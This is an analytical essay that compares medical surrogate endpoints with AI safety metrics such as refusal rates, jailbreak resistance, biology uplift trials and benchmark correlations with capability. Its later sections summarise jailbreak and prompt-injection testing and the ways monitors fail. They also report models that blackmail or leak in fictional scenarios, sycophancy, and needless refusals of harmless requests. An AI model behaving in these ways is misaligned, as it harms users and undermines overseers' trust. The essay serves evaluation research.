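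Whether cholesterol was a valid surrogate for survival depended on the treatment. Across 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones and older drugs, treatment lowered cholesterol by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

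A surrogate that looks natural can also turn out to be almost worthless. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, so researchers used the CD4 count to judge HIV drugs. Fleming and DeMets report on 16 major trials that measured both the count and progression to AIDS or death. The count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials in which treatment helped patients and in 6 of the 8 in which it didn't. Across the 16 trials, a significant improvement in the count raised the chance that the drug helped only from 50% to 54%.

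A treatment can change what a measurement means. Dense bones usually break less easily, and in a four-year trial sodium fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. But women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among women on placebo, apparently because the new bone was brittle. A surrogate can also fail to reflect a real benefit. Interferon gamma reduced serious infections by 70% in children with a rare immune disorder but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measures meant to show whether it worked. The investigators had originally planned a placebo period too short to count infections. If they had kept that plan, they would have discarded a good treatment.

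### Accelerated approval and its confirmatory trials

People with a fatal disease may die waiting for a long trial to measure outcomes. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, at first to get HIV drugs to patients quickly. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) counts 278 such approvals between 1992 and 2021. More than 80% of accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*.

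Cancer trials often use tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival, with mixed results. In a pooled analysis of almost 1,400 patients with advanced bowel cancer, tumours shrank in 11% of patients given the standard drug alone and 23% of those also given a second drug, but survival was almost the same.

*Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, a conference poster covering 1992 to 2025, reports that confirmatory trials verified the benefit for 60% of approvals, while 26% were still in trials and 14% had been withdrawn. Of the approvals no longer in trials, about four in five had their benefit verified.

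A news report by Mauro (2024) describes a less encouraging study of cancer drugs. Of 46 drugs with more than five years of follow-up, 26 had not shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, yet the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval. At most 20 had shown a benefit, so the FDA converted at least nine that had not.

I think the two sets of figures are compatible. "Verified" on the poster means the FDA was satisfied, and the FDA does not always require evidence that patients live longer. RAPS's *Accelerated Approval in Oncology* describes an older FDA review in which the most common endpoint in completed confirmatory trials was the time until the cancer grew or spread. Only 29% of the trials used overall survival. A confirmatory trial that replaces one surrogate with another leaves much of the original question unanswered.

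Some failures are to be expected from a pathway like this. FDA officials have argued that if every drug passed its confirmatory trial, the bar for early approval would be too high, and that seems right, because the agency would be turning away drugs that worked. Early approval makes sense only if the confirmatory trial actually happens and a bad result has consequences. On the poster's figures, verification took a median of about 46 months for approvals from 1992 to 2014 and 34 months for later ones, though the later figure understates the delay because the slowest recent trials haven't finished. A US law of December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug.

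Some drugs also bypass this safeguard. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* covers a study of approvals from 2006 to 2025 that criticizes the FDA for often giving cancer drugs regular approval on surrogate evidence from the start. The makers of those drugs never have to run a confirmatory trial.

### A new intervention reopens the question

Prentice had already written that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. He thought blood pressure might work for comparing two blood pressure drugs but would probably be useless for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Proxies in general are also valid only for particular kinds of intervention, so we can't judge whether a proxy is good without knowing how people will try to change it.

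Prentice allowed that a surrogate established for one screening programme could serve for similar programmes. The case for reusing a surrogate is much stronger when the new intervention works by the same mechanism as the tested ones than when its mechanism is new. A bigger effect on the proxy doesn't make up for a difference in mechanism. Encainide and flecainide had an excellent effect on the proxy, and both the FDA's approval and the trial's entry rules selected for that effect.

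Evidence against a proxy also has limits. The 1989 report on CAST said that nobody knew whether its results applied to other kinds of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review from 2026, accepts the warning against flecainide for people with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to many other heart conditions without direct evidence.

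Even an unproven surrogate can promote progress by helping researchers decide what to study next. Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates in small early trials to find drugs promising enough for a large trial that measures deaths. CAST also promoted progress, because it gave doctors good reason to stop prescribing two drugs that were killing their patients.

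## Refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks

The drugs in CAST acted on a proxy several biological steps away from death. A refusal rate is closer to the harm it stands for. If a chatbot refuses to tell someone how to make a poison, and that person has no other way to find out, the refusal may save a life. Refusal rate is probably closer to a harm than any other AI safety metric in common use, although there are still many ways a higher rate could fail to prevent harm.

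### How testers produce the percentages

To measure a refusal rate, testers send a model a list of harmful requests and a judge counts the refusals. The public test JailbreakBench has 100 such requests, including one for an explanation of how to tamper with voting machines. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a run of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on this list. The model generated its responses partly at random and could refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so testers who send each request only once will get a slightly different rate on each run.

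AIR 2024 is a larger benchmark. Its makers took its categories of harm from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. According to Yu and colleagues, language models wrote most of the prompts and people reviewed them. GPT-4o scores each response 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 1 for a refusal, and the refusal rate is the share of responses that score 1. Its scores agreed well with those of human raters (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the makers report refusal rates without margins of error.

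An attack success rate is measured the same way, except that an attacker first disguises the requests with jailbreaks. It is the share of requests for which the attacker gets a forbidden answer, so lower is better. The rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. An attack that works on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, so testers could honestly report either figure for the same model.

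Rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare for similar reasons. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) compared its results with those of four other benchmarks and found broadly similar trends across models. But it strongly cautions against comparing the scores directly, because the benchmarks use different instructions, settings and definitions of an unsafe answer.

Most safety benchmarks use single exchanges. This is a particular problem for refusal tests, because a real user can rephrase a refused request and ask again.

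### Weighting refusals by real use

A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests will give few harmful answers if hardly anyone makes such requests, and a great many if they are common. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the failure rate by the share of real queries that fall into the category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024 and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The main table in the paper swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence. The appendix has them the right way round and gives these values:

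| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful requests answered per million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model's failure rate is about nine times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but it answers about a thousand times as many harmful requests for sexual content because users ask for it much more often.

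The weighting can reverse the ranking of models across categories. Yu and colleagues write that it leaves the ranking unchanged, which is true only within a category. Claude 3 Opus refuses 84.4% of all AIR 2024 requests, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, refuses 70.9%. But Llama refuses more of the sexual requests (80.2% against 68.8%), which dominate real use. Over the four categories in the table, Llama would answer about 13,700 harmful requests per million queries and Opus about 20,000.

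This doesn't make Llama the safer model. The formula doesn't account for severity, so an explicit story counts as much as encouragement to commit suicide. It also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as the benchmark's versions of them, and WildChat's users may not be typical. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and use the figures only to show that prevalence can change how we read a benchmark.

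The harm a model can do also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark by Yu and colleagues on teenagers' mental health, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate answers equally often (12.5%) in scenarios about suicide attempts. The researchers estimate that the potential harm from the OpenAI model is about 14 times as large, mainly because they assume a platform share of 59% for it and 3% for Claude. This is an estimate of exposure, not of observed harm. Similarly, if one model's failure rate halves while its use triples, it will give more bad answers than before.

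### The liability estimate, factor by factor

A count of harmful answers is still not a measure of harm. The copyright estimate by Yu and colleagues, which came to about $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform, goes further and puts a price on the failures. Its factors come from very different places:

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench's copyright requests, inside known jailbreak templates | The attacks are fixed |
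| Share of queries that are relevant attacks | about 1% | 9,845 of 1,039,785 WildChat queries match well-known jailbreak patterns | Includes attacks unrelated to copyright, and leaves out plain requests for protected text |
| Chance of legal action | about 0.2% | 3,944 new US federal cases a year, divided by about 2 million takedown notices | Many infringing answers probably never lead to a notice |
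| Queries a year | 3.65 million | 1,000 daily users with 10 queries each | An assumption about the platform |
| Damages | $31,591 | 202 US awards from 2011 to 2020 | A typical award, which is lower than the average |

On these figures, the platform gets 36,500 relevant attacks a year and gives 219 infringing answers. About 0.44 of those answers a year would lead to legal action, which is fewer than one case every two years, and the expected cost is about $13,800. The published figure of $10,000 is lower because Yu and colleagues round the factors to powers of ten.

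The damages figure makes the result too low. Yu and colleagues average the logarithms of the awards, which gives a typical award, but an expected cost depends on the ordinary average, which a few huge awards raise. Their high-severity figure, two standard deviations above the typical award on the logarithmic scale, is $2.9 million. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the ordinary average is roughly $400,000, about 13 times the typical award, and the expected liability is nearly $180,000 a year.

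The estimate shows that a failure rate well below 1% can cost a platform a significant amount of money. It doesn't show what any actual platform would pay. It also doesn't show that halving the failure rate would halve the cost, because people might make more attempts if they were refused more often.

Some researchers object to this kind of calculation. Yu and colleagues discuss an argument by Dobbe, who works on system safety, that AI failures emerge from interactions between people and technology, and that we can't treat them like random breakdowns of parts. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear and aviation engineers have the same difficulty and still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the biggest contributors to risk. That seems a fair defence of a rough calculation, as long as nobody uses it to certify a system as safe.

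### Attackers who adapt

In the review by Yu and colleagues, 89% of the benchmarks use fixed test data, whereas real attackers study a defence and adapt to it. Researchers have repeatedly published defences with attack success rates near zero, but these often did much worse once other researchers designed attacks specifically against them. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern for whole models, which can do very well on standard benchmarks and still fail against a persistent attacker.

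A fixed test can't distinguish general resistance from a defence that recognises only the attacks in the test. To tell them apart, testers need attackers who know how the defence works and have time to look for a way around it.

Even then, the result depends on which attacks the testers choose. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a case study on monitors, which are programs that check an AI system for bad behaviour. The institute found that the choice of attack strategy in an evaluation can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

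### Is extra effort a safety gain?

Experts can usually defeat a safeguard eventually, so it is useful to measure how long they take. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on the older system across many requests about biological misuse. The newer system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, about a fortyfold increase in effort. The Institute's attacks have succeeded on every system it has tested, including these two. The answers extracted from these two were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

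The improvement was very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's tests, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking took about five hours of work for biological misuse requests and only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times also varied between recent models from different companies, at around 30 minutes for some and five hours for others. Davies warns that a model can look robust in its developer's safety document but be weak on requests that the developer had worked on less.

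The UK AI Security Institute found little correlation between resistance to attack and general capability (an R² of 0.097 in one comparison), and it attributes the gains in resistance mainly to the effort that companies put into defences. The gains therefore look like real safety work, but it is unclear whether people are any safer if an attack takes seven hours and still succeeds.

Making a model take more hours to jailbreak improves safety if the extra time makes some attackers give up, or lets the developer notice and ban them. Suppose ten people would misuse a model and nine of them won't spend more than an hour trying. A seven-hour barrier stops those nine. But if the tenth person posts a working jailbreak online, the other nine can copy it in minutes, and the barrier stops nobody until the developer fixes the weakness. The benefit depends on how widely people share jailbreaks and how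 quickly the developer responds. With an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves, the developer can't fix copies that people already have, and users can cheaply remove the model's tendency to refuse.

Expert hours are also an unstable measure of how well a defence resists jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Experts presumably took a long time to develop it, but anyone who has such a method needs much less expert time to break the next system. A defence that took seven hours to beat in 2025 may take far less time now, even though the defence hasn't changed.

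The UK AI Security Institute makes a more modest case for safeguards. The cost of building a system with a given capability falls quickly, so dangerous capabilities will eventually be available in systems without good defences. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay that point and create an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. This buffer is progress in itself if it prevents misuse while it lasts, but it contributes to further progress only if people use the time. The Institute estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones, which gives a rough idea of how short the buffer might be.

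### A trial in a biology laboratory

A jailbreak test normally ends when the model produces forbidden content. It doesn't test whether anyone could use that content, and the Institute warns that a compliant answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring harmful capability uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could already do with search engines and other ordinary tools. They express it as a ratio:

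U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means the model gives no help, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made the task possible. They also recommend testing the AI system alone to find out whether the people contributed anything.

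The evidence on uplift in biology depends on how closely the test resembles real laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without scientific training to write instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who used only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

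In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices do the laboratory work itself, some with help from language models and the rest with only the internet. The full set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with the models and 6.6% of those without.

Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The uplift ratio is about 0.8, but with so few successes the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8. The models could have cut the novices' chances to about a fifth or nearly tripled them. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect, and the trial is evidence against an effect that large. A doubling would be much harder to rule out. With the same 6.6% baseline and the 95% statistical power they recommend, a trial would need more than 1,000 participants to detect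 one.

So the trial doesn't show that language models give novices no help in the laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a claim of no effect needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect falls within limits set beforehand. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and today's models are much more capable. Still, it measured something closer to harm than a refusal rate or a set of written instructions, and the large advantage seen in written tasks did not clearly appear in the laboratory.

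If those models gave novices no uplift, making the models refuse more biology requests would have prevented very little harm from novices. Refusals by a newer model that gives real help would prevent more harm, even at the same refusal rate.

Large trials take months, and new models come out faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting the uplift of new models from their scores. That would give safety benchmarks some of the evidence that doctors want before relying on a surrogate endpoint. However, there are few past trials, and a relationship found in older models might not hold for a new one.

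### Whether anyone acts on the score

Even a valid refusal score prevents harm only if somebody uses it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks in universities and companies. They hoped that developers would use benchmarks to measure progress and compare models, and that others would use them to hold developers to account. But the interviewees often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but wasn't sure whether any model developer had adopted it.

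The interviewees in industry said they based their own safety decisions on red-teaming, records of real use and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. One thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, and another worried that the scores could give developers "a false sense" of safety. Li and colleagues found these five people through professional networks and social media, so we can't infer from the interviews how common such views are. The interviews do suggest that a published refusal rate may have little to do with the evidence behind a decision to release a model.

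### What the refused person does next

When a model refuses a request, the person may give up, rephrase it, or go to another model. Refusing more often lowers expected harm mainly when people give up. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for something dangerous, and 900 of them could easily get an equally good answer elsewhere. If the model switches from answering them all to refusing them all, its failure rate falls from 100% to zero, but only 100 people go without the answer. The other 900 get it elsewhere and cause whatever harm they would have caused anyway, though that harm no longer counts against the developer.

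Refusals therefore do the most good when the model could offer help that people can't get from a search engine or a less protected model. The leading models are the most likely to offer such help, and only until others catch up. When the help is already widely available, a better refusal rate mostly moves the harm elsewhere, though the inconvenience may still deter a few people.

A model that refuses more often can also refuse more harmless requests. A nurse might ask about the lethal dose of a drug to keep a patient safe, and a programmer might need to understand an attack to block it. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on refusals in biology, describes a test of 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. This trade-off may not be inevitable, since the paper also cites work in which training models to reason through a request reduced needless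 refusals without making the models less safe. To find out whether a developer has avoided the trade-off, testers need to score a model on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, as some newer benchmarks do.

Needless refusals add up quickly because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and new training raises the refusal rate from 90% to 99% on harmful requests and from 1% to 2% on harmless ones. In a million requests, the model refuses 90 more harmful ones and 9,990 more harmless ones, or 111 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That may well be a good trade-off for requests about dangerous pathogens, but it would be a poor one for offensive jokes.

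## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

Unlike resistance to jailbreaks, many safety scores rise whenever a developer trains a larger model, even if nobody has worked on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for identifying these scores and reports that about half of the safety benchmarks examined follow this pattern.

### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

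Ren and colleagues started with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores wouldn't count for more.

They then reduced each model's 12 numbers to one. Principal component analysis finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the scores vary as much as possible from model to model (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). These weights are the first principal component, and the weighted sum is the model's capability score:

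capability score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

Bᵢ₁ is model i's rescaled score on the first benchmark, and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. If all the weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the capability results for the 26 chat models, and 78.3% for 27 base models, which have had no training as chat assistants. So a model that does well on one capability benchmark usually does well on the others, which makes "general capability" a reasonable term for these models.

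The last step is to compute the capabilities correlation, which is the Spearman correlation between capability scores and safety scores across models, after flipping the sign of any safety score where lower is better. It depends only on how each score ranks the models. It is 100% if the two rankings match, 0% if they are unrelated, and −100% if they are exactly reversed.

Ren and colleagues give an example of a high correlation: scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. They call any correlation below 40% low. The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5%.

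| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers in conversation that a language-model judge prefers | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes similar decisions about people of different groups | 33.2% |
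| GCG | Resists jailbreaks made by an algorithm that adds text to a request | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Fails questions on knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

On this evidence, TruthfulQA and ETHICS are about as closely related to general capability as the two mathematics exams are to each other. QuALITY's place at the top is unsurprising because it is a reading test. It counts as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

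Developers could achieve most of the improvement on some safety benchmarks by using more computation to train their models. Ranking the models by training compute predicts their TruthfulQA ranking as well as the capability score does (83.1%).

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but their scores correlate with general capability in opposite directions. A likely reason is that ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise the right thing to do, while MACHIAVELLI records what the model does. Ren and colleagues suggest this explanation but warn against using it to guess a benchmark's correlation without measuring it.

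The warning is justified because plausible arguments often fail here. One such argument is that resistance to deliberately misleading inputs is different from intelligence. That seems true of jailbreaks, but scores on ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, have an 81.5% correlation with general capability. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to an ordinary language benchmark. Its correlation is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the unaltered benchmark, so the attacks barely changed what the test measured.

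Ren and colleagues describe MACHIAVELLI's correlation with general capability as low, but it is below their 40% threshold only because it is negative. At −49.9%, the correlation is moderately strong, and more capable models tended to behave worse. However, the models' scores on this benchmark differed little, and a rank correlation doesn't show how large the differences are.

### Calibration and the Brier score

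The choice of formula can also turn a safety score into a capability score. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know how much to trust an answer.

Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose a model states confidence c for a group of answers and gets a share p of them right. The average squared gap for the group is

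p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The term (p − c)² is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The term p(1 − p), called refinement, depends only on accuracy, and it shrinks as accuracy rises for a model that is right more than half the time.

Suppose two models are both perfectly calibrated. One is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, so its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The other is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, so its score is 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second score is much better, although both models have a calibration error of zero (the first term in each sum). A third model that is also right 90% of the time but assigns 100% confidence to every answer would score 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. It is overconfident, but its score is still much better than that of the perfectly calibrated 60% model.

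Ren and colleagues found this effect in real models. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the square root of its calibration term had a correlation of only 20.1%. For image-recognition models, the two figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy stays roughly fixed, but it is misleading for comparing the calibration of different models.

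When calibration was measured alone, chat models had an error 11.5% higher on average than base models, so the extra training that makes a model a better assistant seems to have made its confidence less reliable.

### A safer system and credit for safety research

A hospital would probably still choose the model that is right 90% of the time. Its patients would get fewer wrong answers, whether the improvement came from a safety team or from a larger model.

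Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety advances. The term can lead readers to confuse whether a system became safer with whether safety research made it safer. A company that trains a larger model and announces a breakthrough in safety research is wrong to credit that research, but the new model may still cause less harm. In this report, a gain from scale counts as progress if it lowers expected harm. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents.

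But scale also changes other kinds of harm. WMDP's correlation of −87.5% means that more capable models tended to contain more knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Suppose accidents with a system cause 80 units of harm a year and deliberate misuse causes 20. If a larger model halves the accidents and triples the misuse, the total is still 100, but a truthfulness benchmark would show only the improvement.

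Ren and colleagues' claim that risk does not *necessarily* fall as capability rises is well supported. They overstate their findings when they write that safety work which raises scores through capability does not reduce overall risk. They measured correlations between test scores, which can't show whether total harm rose or fell.

Their main argument is that safety researchers should aim for *differential safety progress*, meaning technical improvements that help safety more than they help a system's other properties. If a safety property improves with scale, it will probably improve as models grow anyway, so researchers should work on problems that will remain or get worse. This is close to Dellsén's idea that promoting progress means producing more of it than would otherwise have happened. Suppose a team removes a kind of error that would have disappeared in next year's larger models.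 The team prevents a year of harm, which may be worth a lot, but it might have prevented harm for much longer by working on sycophancy.

I find this argument convincing as a rule of thumb, but a high correlation with capabilities is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because the companies that train the most capable models also tend to spend the most on safety. Even if scale did not improve a safety property, those companies would still have the highest scores on both capabilities and safety. Results from base models partly address this concern, since nobody has yet trained them to be safe assistants. TruthfulQA's correlation with capabilities among base models is 69.7%, so chat training can't explain most of the relationship.

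A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability can result from successful safety research. If researchers invent a training method that improves robustness more in larger models, and every developer adopts it, robustness will start to rise with capability. Ren and colleagues count this as a success and would then move researchers to other problems. Someone who saw only the correlation might conclude that robustness had improved without any safety research.

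A low correlation with general capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either. Ranking models by the number of vowels in their names would probably give a correlation near zero, and so would a safety test with so few questions that its results were mostly chance. Ren and colleagues say of the bias benchmarks that low correlations do not validate the data.

Developers sometimes misuse a benchmark's score despite a warning from its makers. The BBQ bias test includes questions whose answers are stated in the text, which its makers present as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias. The comparison questions have a capabilities correlation of 76.8%. According to Ren and colleagues, prominent developers such as Google DeepMind have still reported results on these questions as a safety metric.

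### Tests of AI agents

The 2024 study mostly covered tests in which a model answers questions. Many newer safety benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these newer benchmarks, with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, to find out whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's.

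In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few to conclude much. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

R-Judge repeats the lesson of the Brier score. Its main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that labels everything unsafe catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its verdicts are right because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is

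2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This beats 5 of the 21 models with valid results, although the program can't tell a safe record from an unsafe one.

How closely R-Judge tracks capability also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, F1 has a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. The share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe, calculated from the same answers, has a correlation of only 0.16.

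On some agent tests, a lack of skill can look like safety. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score, 0.89, but was one of the least capable. It recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge. In InjecAgent, it gave valid output on 116 of 300 items. Its resistance to prompt injection is 12% if we treat the invalid outputs as successful attacks and 74% if we treat them as safe. Either choice would distort a comparison with stronger models, which usually give valid output.

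The audit also shows how unreliable correlations from a few models can be. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm with 7 models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (0.02). When they drew random sets of 7 from the 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 2024 study had more models, but still not many. If its 26 models were independent, the correlation of −28.4% for the GCG jailbreaks would have a 95% interval of roughly −60% to 12%. The true interval is wider because many of the models are related.

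Some agent scores seem to measure something other than capability. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, safety scores on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with safety scores on a separate set of jailbreak prompts (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97, 19 models). Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that AgentHarm measures that tendency, but not that it measures safety in general.

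Wang and colleagues also extended part of the study to about 40 models from 12 developers and compared models of similar capability. The developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in rankings for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and more than half for resisting jailbreaks. This doesn't prove that the companies' safety work caused the differences, since MMLU and GPQA may miss relevant skills. But these differences would be hard to explain if safety scores simply followed capability.

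Wang and colleagues ran each model in the audit only once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all their analyses exploratory. MMLU and GPQA don't test planning or tool use, which are probably the most important skills for an agent. None of the tests measured harm in real use.

### Which findings hold for newer models

The 2026 study by Desai and colleagues is the broadest check on the 2024 results. Of its 56 benchmarks, 17 test capability and 39 test safety. Desai and colleagues dropped four because the leading models' scores barely differed from the typical model's, and another four because scores depended on whether models followed the answer format. They also repeated the main analyses separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later.

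The finding that ethics tests track capability seems to hold. Desai and colleagues checked whether assuming a separate underlying ability for each of two benchmarks predicted a model's answers better than assuming one ability for both. They measured prediction accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved accuracy by only 0.012 for an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark, the same as for two capability benchmarks. The improvement was 0.062 for refusing harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals, which are different abilities.

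They followed an earlier benchmark suite in classing TruthfulQA as a test of knowledge, alongside MMLU and medical exam questions. This also agrees with the 2024 result.

Overall, safety benchmarks track capability less closely than these examples suggest. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, but the average difference was only 0.04 (0.04 for older models and 0.06 for newer ones). The difference is clearer for BBQ accuracy, which correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The gap was 0.12 among older models and 0.18 among newer ones, so the problem persists in newer models.

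More capable models still do worse on privacy and on a group of "unsafe behaviour" tests that includes WMDP and a test of sycophancy. This matches the negative correlations from 2024. The WMDP result is harder to interpret because Desai and colleagues scored refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks hazardous knowledge or only that it refuses to share it, and a jailbreak might overcome the refusal.

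The negative relationship has become less certain for other tests of what models tend to do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Some of the most capable models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the least safe. The paper measured capability by LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. Ren and colleagues had studied the same ranking, then called Chatbot Arena, as a test of *alignment*, and found a capabilities correlation of 62.1%.

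Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44. It weakened to −0.16 with 40 models, though the data are also consistent with no change.

Jailbreak resistance had a weak negative correlation with general capability in 2024, between −0.28 and −0.43. Wang and colleagues found correlations of 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60). The two studies used different attacks, so the difference between their results may not reflect a real change. Alternatively, leading developers may have trained their models against attacks like the ones Wang and colleagues used, which were published in 2023. In either case, the correlation is much weaker than for TruthfulQA.

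The 2024 and 2026 results give no reason to expect a single safety score to be as informative as the capability score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that, across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, one underlying factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. In 2024, one capability component explained 70.8%. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but a developer's claim that its model has become "safer" on average could hide large differences between kinds of safety.

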